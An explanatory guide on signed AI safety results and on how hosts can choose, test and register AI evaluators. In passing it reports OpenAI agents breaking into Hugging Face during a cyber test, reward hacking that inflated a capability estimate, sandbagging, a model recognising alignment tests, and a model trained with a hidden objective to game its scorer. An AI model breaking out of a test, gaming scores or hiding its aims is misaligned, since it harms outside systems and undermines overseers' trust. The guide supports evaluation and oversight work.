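# Recognising AI evaluators and trusting their signed safety results

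## What a signed safety result is and who relies on it

A signed safety result is a digitally signed statement by an organisation that has tested an AI model, describing what it tested and what it found. The signature is a short piece of data that lets anyone check which cryptographic key approved the statement and whether the text has changed since. An evaluator is an organisation that does such testing or reviews a developer's safety practices. Those who rely on its results are mostly deciding what to do with a model. A cloud company decides whether to host it, a firm whether to buy it, a regulator whether to allow it, and a developer whether to release its own model. A gate is the point at which a person or program makes such a decision based on stated evidence, and the gate operator is whoever sets and runs the rules there.

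Demand for outside testing is growing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of eight developers, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. It exempts models of proven comparable safety and developers who cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

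Suppose a model's developer sends a cloud host a PDF report that names an evaluator and concludes that the model passed a test of its ability to help with cyberattacks. The host has to work out who wrote the report, which version of the model the evaluator tested, and whether to believe the conclusion. Anyone with ordinary office software could have made the file or changed a number in it.

Even when everyone is honest, a safety result may apply to a different version of the model from the one released. According to the Future of Life Institute, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final launch candidate. A pass on an early snapshot is weaker evidence about the model that customers get.

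### Digests, keys, signatures and certificates

A digest is a short fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-page letter or several hundred gigabytes of model weights. The same file always gives the same digest. Changing one character produces a completely different digest. A digest identifies an exact version of a file because nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one.

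A model usually consists of many files. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI recommends listing a digest of each file in one document, the manifest, and signing the manifest. The developer can also use the manifest to compute a root digest for the whole model. The recipient recalculates the digests from the files on disk and compares them with the list, and any mismatch means that something has changed.

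A digest alone does not protect against a forger, who can replace both the file and the digest next to it, so the signer adds a signature. The signer's software generates a pair of linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everybody. To sign a statement, the software computes the statement's digest and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's software then checks the statement and signature using the public key, and returns "valid" only if the statement matches, to the last byte, the one that the holder of the private key signed. Today's computers cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The signed statement remains as readable as before.

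A signed safety result is a statement, signed by the evaluator, that includes the digest of the model it tested. A host that holds the model's files can compute their digest and check whether it matches the one in the statement. A buyer who only reaches the model over the internet doesn't have the files, and must rely on someone else's assurance that the model answering is the one the evaluator tested.

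A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner, so anyone can generate a pair of keys and label it with a famous evaluator's name. A certificate is a separate signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named holder for a stated period. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* gives people who sign models three options: issue their own certificate, get one from a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for other people's keys), or use Sigstore, a public service that spares them from looking after a long-lived key. Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-issued certificates, in which holders vouch for themselves. Long-lived keys can leak, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, and signatures made with a stolen key look exactly like the owner's.

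### What a signature settles

A gate operator with a signed result in hand has four separate questions to answer:

- Is the statement unaltered?
- Whose key signed it?
- Is that organisation competent to run this test, and independent of the developer?
- Is the finding true?

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the statement since it was signed. It identifies the organisation behind the statement only if the gate operator already has good reason to link the signing key to that organisation, such as a certificate. It does not show that the evaluator is competent or independent, or that the statement is true.

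The Coalition for Secure AI advises recipients to decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature. This is the right order, because a valid signature from an unknown party gives no reason to believe the contents. The Coalition also says that recipients can believe the contents once the signature proves valid, and can trust the signer less in future if a claim turns out to be false. This is reasonable for a digest or a file list but rather weak for a safety finding, because the correction comes only after someone discovers the error, and the model may have been in service for months by then.

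A genuine report can still have serious limits. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, two staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators acknowledged having to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated well below those of human researchers. The report's authorship is not in doubt, so a signature would not have made it more reliable.

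Developers' reports about themselves can also have gaps in their arguments that a signature would not fix. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

### Three meanings of "attestation"

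Much of the writing on this subject uses the word "attestation", and it has at least three meanings.

A signed safety result is a kind of attestation. In software security, an attestation is a signed statement by an identified party about some file or process, and in-toto, an open framework for such statements, uses the word in this sense.

Hardware attestation is a report that a processor produces about itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as cryptographically signed evidence from hardware components about their identity, configuration and operating state. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how this would work for a model that scores grant applications. When the protected part of the machine starts up, the processor measures the code, the model weights, the prompt template and the security settings, chains the measurements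 together and signs them with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outside party then compares the signed measurement with a published list of what should be there. The chip's signature is evidence of what the machine loaded, but it doesn't show whether the test was any good.

Accountants use "attestation" to mean an engagement in which a practitioner examines a client's claim against agreed criteria and issues a report on it. The report carries the firm's name and professional liability, and the engagement need not involve cryptography. An evaluator could perform such an engagement and publish the outcome as a signed statement. Both senses of "attestation" would then apply, and the reader would have to know which one the writer means.

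Sometimes "attestation" has none of these meanings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on which the evaluator Apollo Research works at OpenAI. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides "formal attestation", which seems to mean only official confirmation. It is safest to use "attestation" alone for the signed statement and "hardware attestation" for the chip's report.

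### Who does what

The developer makes the model and supplies it for testing. The evaluator tests it and reports the results. The gate operator keeps a recognised list of the evaluators whose results it accepts, with the risk areas, keys and dates for which it accepts each. A register keeper, usually a state, maintains a wider list of evaluators that gate operators may consult. California has passed a law to create such a list. An accreditation body formally finds that an organisation is competent to do a defined kind of testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says accreditation standards for this field are still at an early stage.

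One organisation can hold several of these roles. A developer that decides whether to release its own model is also a gate operator, and a government may run both a register and a testing institute.

Nonprofits, companies and governments were all evaluating AI models in late 2026. METR is a nonprofit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names it alongside the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, and both tested GPT-5 before release. In China, the developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. The boundaries are not always clear, since the Future of Life Institute's list of outside testers for GPT-5 includes Microsoft's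 AI Red Team, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

What the developer asked the evaluator to do also matters. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of work. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning. In robustness work, they apply their own methods. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. Supplementation is less about checking the developer's safety claims than about helping to design or run its tests, so a gate operator who sees a well-known name on such a report could easily mistake it for an independent verdict.

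### How results reach readers now

Much of what outside evaluators find reaches the public through the developer. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI printed agreed excerpts in the system card for GPT-5, the document it issues with a new model, and had the final say over what went in. One evaluator, METR, also published its full report. Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers. It paid them for their time and received their analyses and raw data, then had its own experts rate the severity of the findings and write the reports. The institute found no mention of external testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

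Evaluators publish under their own names, often after the developer has removed confidential material. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that four organisations are now assessing OpenAI's systems from inside, and that OpenAI will redact material before they can publish. In November, METR reported on how fast Anthropic was developing its systems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the company had redacted a lot and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

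A safety result is usually published as a web page with a PDF. METR (2026) posted its review of Anthropic's February risk report as two PDFs, an original and an updated version, and promised another update if Anthropic's public text changed in ways that affected METR's opinions. This is conscientious, but it means that anyone who receives one of these files by email has to find out whether it is still current.

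Some websites mark results as verified. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a "verified" badge for a benchmark score when a valid token shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect, an open-source testing tool. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* offers a tick to any organisation that submits its results through its Hugging Face account. In both cases the reader must trust the platform, because there is no evaluator's signature to check elsewhere.

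### How far signing has got

Developers already sign models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. The signature is evidence that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, not of how the model behaves. The coalition also lists test scores among the claims that a party could sign in the same way, and anyone may add such a claim about someone else's model.

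Signed test results are much rarer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the evaluation services that Amazon, OpenAI and Google sell or have sold provides signed results. He puts cryptographically attestable evaluation results in the category "requires R&D", roughly five to ten years away. That seems right for a mathematical proof that a test ran as described on a frontier model, but much too pessimistic for an ordinary signature on a report, which needs no new research. The software company Akka already sells a tool that, according to its *Signed evidence*, ends every adversarial test run with a signed record of the model's name, the dataset, the attacks tried and the outcome of each. Akka suggests handing the record to an auditor, so the signer is presumably the company under audit, and an independent evaluator is still needed afterwards.

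Other work is still at the planning or prototype stage. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for testing AI agents. Its authors say the current release produces unsigned files that anyone in the chain could edit, and they list signing as future work. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses secure hardware to let the evaluator and developer keep secrets from each other during a test, but Google's services sign and verify the hardware report, and the authors have not yet scaled the method to the largest models.

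No public example has surfaced of an independent evaluator issuing signed results that a host, buyer or regulator then checks before approving a model. Private arrangements may exist, and some published PDFs may carry signatures that their publishers don't advertise. For now, a careful host, buyer or regulator relies on a cruder check and downloads the report from the evaluator's own website. The browser checks the site's certificate, which is decent evidence that the file came from there. But only the person who downloaded the file has that evidence, so a colleague who receives a forwarded copy would have to check its origin again.

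### An invented example: one host, one model, three evaluators

In the invented example used below, host H is a cloud company deciding whether to serve model M, made by developer D. H recognises three evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it is | Does D pay it? | H recognises it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Donor-funded nonprofit | No | Cyber risk |
| B | Company | Yes | Cyber risk and biology |
| C | Government institute | No | Cyber risk and biology |

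For each risk area, H requires passing results from two recognised evaluators, a number called the quorum. At least one result must come from an evaluator that D does not pay, and neither result may be more than 90 days old.

For cyber risk, H can rely on any two of the three evaluators. D pays only B, so every pair includes an evaluator that D does not pay, and H's rule about payment has no effect until H recognises a second evaluator that D pays. For biology, H recognises only B and C, so it needs results from both. If C's biology result reaches its ninety-first day before C can test again, H must refuse M, although nothing about M has changed. Under its rules, H could not count a biology report on M from A, even if the report were excellent and correctly signed.

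## Choosing which evaluators to recognise

A gate operator should decide whose results it accepts before any result arrives. If it waits until a favourable report on a popular model is on the desk, the wish to approve the model will colour its view of the evaluator. A sound admission procedure takes every applicant through the same steps:

1. Define the risk area in which the operator needs results.
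2. Request an admission file from the evaluator.
3. Test the evaluator's competence in that area.
4. Examine its independence.
5. Check its security.
6. Grant recognition with a stated scope and an expiry date, or refuse it and give reasons.

The file is sometimes enough to reject an applicant. If it shows that a developer owns the applicant, nobody needs to spend weeks testing the applicant's competence.

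### What the published requirements ask for

Gate operators have no agreed standard to copy. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR in November 2026 that there is not yet a standard for embedded evaluators, outside staff who work in a developer's offices. But several organisations have published their own requirements.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) sets out eight principles for auditing AI developers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) mostly covers how to run a test and report it. The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, in September 2026. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access as its own employees and published four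 requirements, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists as expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that independence means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

| | Anthropic | AI Evaluator Forum | OpenAI | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
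|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Includes noticing when a test has gone wrong | Deep expertise in each risk area, from several evaluators | Checks for known errors in every test | Deep expertise, with consortia where one organisation lacks it |
| Independence | No equity, no financial or operational dependence | No ownership or control by developers, no other significant business with them, no pay tied to findings | Not covered in the May guidance | Open finances, standard contract terms, cooling-off periods between jobs |
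| Access | Reaches training and safeguards | Broad, with its limits made public | Reasoning traces where a test for deception needs them | Deep, in proportion to the assurance sought |
| Publication | Free, apart from narrow redactions | Full editorial control for the evaluator | Report gives the claim, set-up, budget and checks | Standard report, with a fuller version for boards and some regulators |

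A gate operator can examine an evaluator's expertise and independence at admission. Access and freedom to publish vary from job to job because the developer grants them. METR has employee-level access at Anthropic, but Mother Jones reports that its work at OpenAI will be narrower than METR had proposed. A gate operator therefore can't assume that the Anthropic terms apply to a METR result on an OpenAI model. At admission, the operator should ask what minimum terms the evaluator will accept, and then require each result to state the terms that applied.

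Some of Anthropic's own arrangements with evaluators don't meet the criteria it lists. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires this of new evaluators while they learn how its models work. That may be reasonable for a probation period, but an outside host should not treat a report from the lowest tier as free of Anthropic's influence.

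*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit can support. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and looks at the company as a whole. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so a gate operator that required either today would approve nothing. Each signed result should include the level, since it describes the audit and not the auditor.

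### Defining the risk area

Skill in one risk area is weak evidence of skill in another, so each recognition should cover a single area. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence institute RUSI, describes a field made up mostly of specialists. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue aims of their own, METR measures how much general work an AI can do, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Recognising Irregular for every risk area would let it vouch for a model's safety in biology.

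The definition has to be narrow enough to test. "Cyber risk" could mean that a model finds flaws in software, that it can run a whole attack on a company, or that users can get past its refusals with prompts. OpenAI distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. Host H, the invented cloud company, might ask whether model M, with its safeguards on, gives a moderately skilled user real help in breaking into a corporate network. Answering that requires testing both capability and safeguards, so an evaluator that has only measured capability has not shown that it can answer Host H's question.

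Dividing the work this way can leave gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that isolated tests of a model may misrepresent the risk, because harm can also come from a company's hardware, its management or a model it uses only internally. A host can partly close these gaps by treating the developer's safety practices as a separate risk area.

### The admission file

The operator should ask every applicant for the same documents:

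- its legal name, owners and directors, which the operator can check against official registers;
- its funders, and the share of its income that comes from each AI developer;
- the people who would do the work, with their experience and financial ties;
- three recent reports in the risk area, at least one of them unwelcome to the developer;
- its usual contract terms on access, redaction and publication;
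- its security arrangements.

Some evaluators already publish part of this. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions and asks evaluators about the circumstances of a test and their conflicts of interest. WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that several organisations have adopted it voluntarily. Their answers can be frank. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it only four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had. A gate operator should give the result less weight but count the disclosure in SecureBio's favour.

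### Testing competence

In many safety tests, the evaluator tries to get a model to do something dangerous, and the model passes if the evaluator fails. An unskilled evaluator will therefore tend to pass dangerous models. In one set of cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the top budget. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million tokens would have substantially underestimated how well a model could carry out cyberattacks.

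Evaluators can also overestimate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

The applicant's past reports are the easiest evidence to check. Besides reward hacking, OpenAI wants reports to address refusals that hide what a model can do, test answers the model has already seen, faulty test questions, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Apollo's work on GPT-5.5 is a good example because it included a caveat that a weaker evaluator might have left out. The model answered correctly even when it had a reason to do badly, which is reassuring, but Apollo also reported that in 52% of those samples the model's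 reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test.

These evaluators test OpenAI's models, so a gate operator should read OpenAI's advice with that in mind. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. This makes sense for finding out what OpenAI's models can do, but a host that compares models from several developers may want each one tested with the tools that suit it best.

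### Proficiency tests with planted flaws

A proficiency test gives more direct evidence of an evaluator's skill than its past reports, which show only what it chose, or was able, to publish. Medical and chemical laboratories have long taken such tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it knows and scores their answers. For AI evaluators, the organiser would train some models to have a particular flaw, mix them with models that have none, and hand over the set without saying which is which. One flawed model might write working attack code only when the request contains a certain phrase. The set needs clean models because otherwise an evaluator that reported a flaw in every model would get full marks.

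Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a small exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scores a model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the program gave those recipes higher scores. Four teams who did not know about this hidden objective had three days to investigate, and three found it. Those three could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send it questions. One team with restricted access is too few to show that access made the difference. Still, an organiser would be wise to give an evaluator no more access in the test than it will have on the job.

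Such exercises involve small numbers, so their results leave a lot of doubt. Suppose an evaluator finds 8 of 10 planted flaws. Its score is 80%, but its true detection rate, the share it would find over a very long series of similar flaws, could be well above or below that. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the score reasonably well, which here runs from about 44% to 97%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the evaluator would find 8 or more of the 10 only about 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, the evaluator would find 8 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time.

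| Flaws found | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Narrower intervals take a lot of time to obtain. At three days per model, as in the Anthropic exercise, a team would need 150 days for 50 flawed models, plus more time for the clean ones.

With only ten flaws to find, a test can screen out weak evaluators but can't rank the good ones. If the pass mark is eight, an evaluator that averages 50% of flaws in the long run has about a 5% chance of passing, and one that averages 90% has a 93% chance. One that averages 80% will fail about one time in three, which is harsh, so the operator could offer a second attempt with fresh models. This would raise the 50% evaluator's chance of passing to about 11%.

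Planted flaws are also limited to those somebody thought of. A good score is evidence that the evaluator can find problems of the same general kind, but much weaker evidence that it can find problems that arise by accident in training.

### Examining independence

The open letter gives three grounds for refusing an evaluator: a frontier developer owns or governs it, has other significant business with it, or makes its reward depend on the findings. The applicant's ownership records, accounts and contracts should be enough to check all three. The rule about other business would exclude some well-known companies. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is to evaluate Anthropic's models. WUSF reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to companies. If that business is significant, Accenture does not meet the letter's condition.

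Personal and financial ties are harder to judge. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to repeated contracts from a single developer, shares that staff still hold from earlier jobs there, and the prospect of future jobs there. AEF-1 addresses some of these ties, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it leaves large gaps. He says its employment questions miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and starts an evaluator with money from his father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company, and the sister offers her brother a job during the evaluation.

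A gate operator can close most of these gaps with better questions. It can ask each member of the testing team to declare their own and their close family's shares, jobs and consulting over the past two years, and any job offers under discussion. It can also ask about the AI shareholdings of every donor that supplies more than, say, a tenth of the budget. The operator need not refuse an evaluator that declares such ties. Most people who understand frontier models have worked with the companies that build them, so a strict ban on past ties might leave nobody competent on the list.

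Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access, and no form will fix that. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. After the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings. But according to The Indian Express, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. An evaluator can feel this pressure without taking money from the developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that changing the balance of power would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Until such laws exist, a gate operator can at least ask whether the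 evaluator has ever declined a job because the terms were too poor.

Deep access makes an evaluator somewhat dependent on the developer. The METR team at Anthropic works in the company's offices and on its computers, so it can hardly be operationally independent in the literal sense. The gate operator needs to know whether the team keeps its own copy of its findings and can publish them if the developer ends the arrangement.

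### Checking security

An evaluator with deep access has things worth stealing. If its security is poor, developers have good reason to give it less access, which makes its tests less informative. Hurel and colleagues identify seven categories of risk when outsiders test a model. The table pairs each category with evidence that a gate operator could reasonably accept.

| Risk | Evidence from the evaluator |
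|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Weights stay on the developer's machines or on isolated ones |
| Reconstruction of its capabilities | Limits on bulk queries, and logs of them |
| Manipulation of the model | Matching digests of the files before and after the test |
| Bypass of its safeguards | Restricted storage for attack methods that worked |
| Accidental exposure | Written rules on what may leave the test environment |
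| Stolen credentials | Individual accounts with physical security keys |
| Access that outlasts the job | Records showing that accounts closed on time |

The report, which Google supported, draws on three workshops and engagement with 39 experts. It covers only closed models, whose weights are not public, and it describes its severity ratings as indicative. Its most useful idea for a gate operator is to match the precautions to the type of access an evaluator has. The report considers each of the seven risks under six types of access, which range from sending queries to reaching the model's internals and the computers it runs on. An evaluator that only sends queries never holds the model's weights, so requiring it to have an isolated data centre would keep small organisations off the list for no benefit.

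Gate operators should also ask how the evaluator keeps an AI agent from attacking other people's systems during a test. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face. A satisfactory answer would include a network diagram, a record of attempts to break out of the test environment, and the name of someone with authority to stop the run.

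Some security measures weaken evaluators' independence. According to The Indian Express, developers and evaluators have discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to whole organisations, it would make an evaluator dependent on a single developer. Anthropic and METR have a better arrangement, in which even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, Clubic reports. This protects Anthropic's secrets and leaves the rest of METR free to test Anthropic's rivals.

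### Granting recognition

The operator should recognise an evaluator by adding a precise entry to the recognised list. The entry gives the evaluator's name, the risk area, the kinds of claim and model covered, the minimum access required for a test, and the first and last dates of recognition. It also records any ties the operator has decided to accept, so that the gate's rules can account for them. The operator adds the evaluator's public key after confirming whose it is.

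Recognition needs an expiry date because an evaluator can change a lot in a year. Its best biologist may leave, or a developer may become its largest customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold, and the same reasoning applies to the recognition of evaluators. Twelve months seems a sensible maximum. A change of owner or a large new contract with a developer should trigger an earlier review, and serious misconduct may warrant removal from the list.

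### Who should keep the list

A developer that decides for itself which evaluators to recognise can choose ones that are easy to satisfy. Experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both select their own reviewers, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the team. Developers have practical reasons to make the choice themselves. They can open their systems immediately to people they trust with their secrets, and no law yet obliges them to let anyone in. The choices so far have not been bad, but nothing prevents worse ones in future. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive promised, but still calls the four organisations it chose good picks. A developer could partly address the concern by publishing its criteria and the names of the evaluators it turned down.

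A host or buyer can keep its own list instead. Neither built the model or has a reputation at stake in it, although a host earns money by serving popular models. The main drawback is the work involved. A hospital that buys an AI system cannot train twenty test models to find out whether an evaluator is good, and if every buyer tried, evaluators would spend much of their time on admission files.

Evaluators might share the work through an association. Koivula and Tlaie recount that the German inspection organisations known as TÜV began this way. After a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. As the insurer, it stood to lose money if its inspectors missed a fault. An association of AI evaluators that wouldn't lose money by missing a fault has less reason to be strict.

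The AI Evaluator Forum is the obvious candidate today. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that its twelve members share people and funders with each other and with the AI industry. He notes, for instance, that a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce, and that the head of Guidelight, another member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Some overlap is normal in a small, new field and doesn't prove that anyone's judgement suffered. The overlap is a better reason not to let the members decide whom to admit, since they would be ruling on their own competitors.

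*Frontier AI Auditing* favours a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would give its list of accredited auditors more legitimacy than any private list has. The body might also be slow or open to political pressure, and a government with its own testing institute would have an interest in its decisions. Common criteria could also come from a group of states. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, offers guidance for outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

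A short list favours the evaluators already on it, whoever keeps the list. Applicants need past reports to be recognised, and they need access to models to write those reports, but developers tend to give access to evaluators they know. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The argument for a short list is that the operator can examine each evaluator properly, while a long one lets developers shop around for the most lenient. A good compromise is to let newcomers take a proficiency test if they have no track record. The operator could then recognise them provisionally, counting their results only alongside a result from an established evaluator.

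The proficiency test is the most expensive part of admission and the easiest for operators to share. The most sensible arrangement is probably for a common body to run the tests and publish every score, while each gate operator decides which scores and which ties it will accept.

### Admitting A, B and C

Host H invites evaluators A, B and C to apply for recognition in both cyber risk and biology. In each area, H gives them ten models with planted flaws and ten clean ones. To pass, an evaluator must find at least eight flaws and raise no more than one false alarm.

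| Evaluator | Risk area | Flaws found | False alarms | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cyber | 8 of 10 | 0 | Admit |
| A | Biology | 4 of 10 | 1 | Refuse |
| B | Cyber | 9 of 10 | 1 | Admit after a security fix |
| B | Biology | 8 of 10 | 0 | Admit after a security fix |
| C | Cyber | 8 of 10 | 1 | Admit |
| C | Biology | 9 of 10 | 0 | Admit |

A's biology score has an interval of 12% to 74%, which overlaps with B's interval of 44% to 97%, so H can't be certain that A is worse than B at biology. H still refuses A for biology, because applicants have to show that they are competent, and invites A to try again in six months. A's file also shows that a foundation supplying 15% of its budget owns shares in D, the developer of model M. H records the shareholding and admits A for cyber risk, since A could survive without that donor.

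B earns a fifth of its income from testing D's models. D pays a fixed fee whatever B finds and has no other business with B, so B meets the open letter's conditions. H marks B as paid by D so the gate's rule about payment applies to B's results. The security check finds that two former employees of B can still log in to its test systems. H withholds recognition for nine days, until B closes the accounts and shows H the records.

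C takes no money from D, but it belongs to a ministry that is trying to persuade D to build a data centre in the country. H notes this in C's entry and asks C to state in every result whether the ministry requested any changes. All three recognitions run for twelve months.

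## Using state registers, accreditation and licences

Host H did a lot of work to admit evaluators A, B and C, and an official list could save it some of that work next time. How much work it saves depends on what the keeper of the list did before adding a name.

Registration means that an evaluator has filed information about itself and accepted certain duties, but the keeper of the register may never have looked at its work. Accreditation means that an authorised body has examined the evaluator's competence. Designation means that a state has approved the evaluator against published criteria and can withdraw the approval. A licence is an approval the evaluator must have before it may do the work.

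A register's name is a poor guide to what its members had to show to join. California will soon keep a register that auditors must join before they can sell certain audits. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the law does not require anyone to examine an auditor's skill first.

### Who must register in California

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register, and SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes California as the first American state to regulate who may audit AI.

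From 1 January 2029, California will bar anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. For instance, an auditor might check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, as another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to do.

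This definition is narrow. An evaluator that measures how well model M can break into a corporate network is probably not conducting a covered audit, because it is studying the model and not the developer's compliance with a statute. Much of the testing that matters most at a gate may therefore fall outside the compulsory part of the law. The evaluator can apparently still register voluntarily, since the law defines an "AI auditor" more broadly, as anyone who assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party. A gate operator shouldn't count an evaluator's absence from the register against it.

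An auditor that registers must file:

- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

The agency will publish all this with a registration number and a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The operating procedure is the most useful item for a gate operator because it publicly commits the auditor to a way of working. But auditors may redact trade secrets from it, and a heavily redacted procedure is of little use. Auditors also have 90 days to report a material change, so an entry can legally be three months out of date.

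### Independence rules and audit reports

Under AB 1405, an auditor may not take on a covered audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not audit a system it helped to design or run, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Reasonable pay for the audit is not a conflict by itself, so B's fixed fee from developer D would be lawful.

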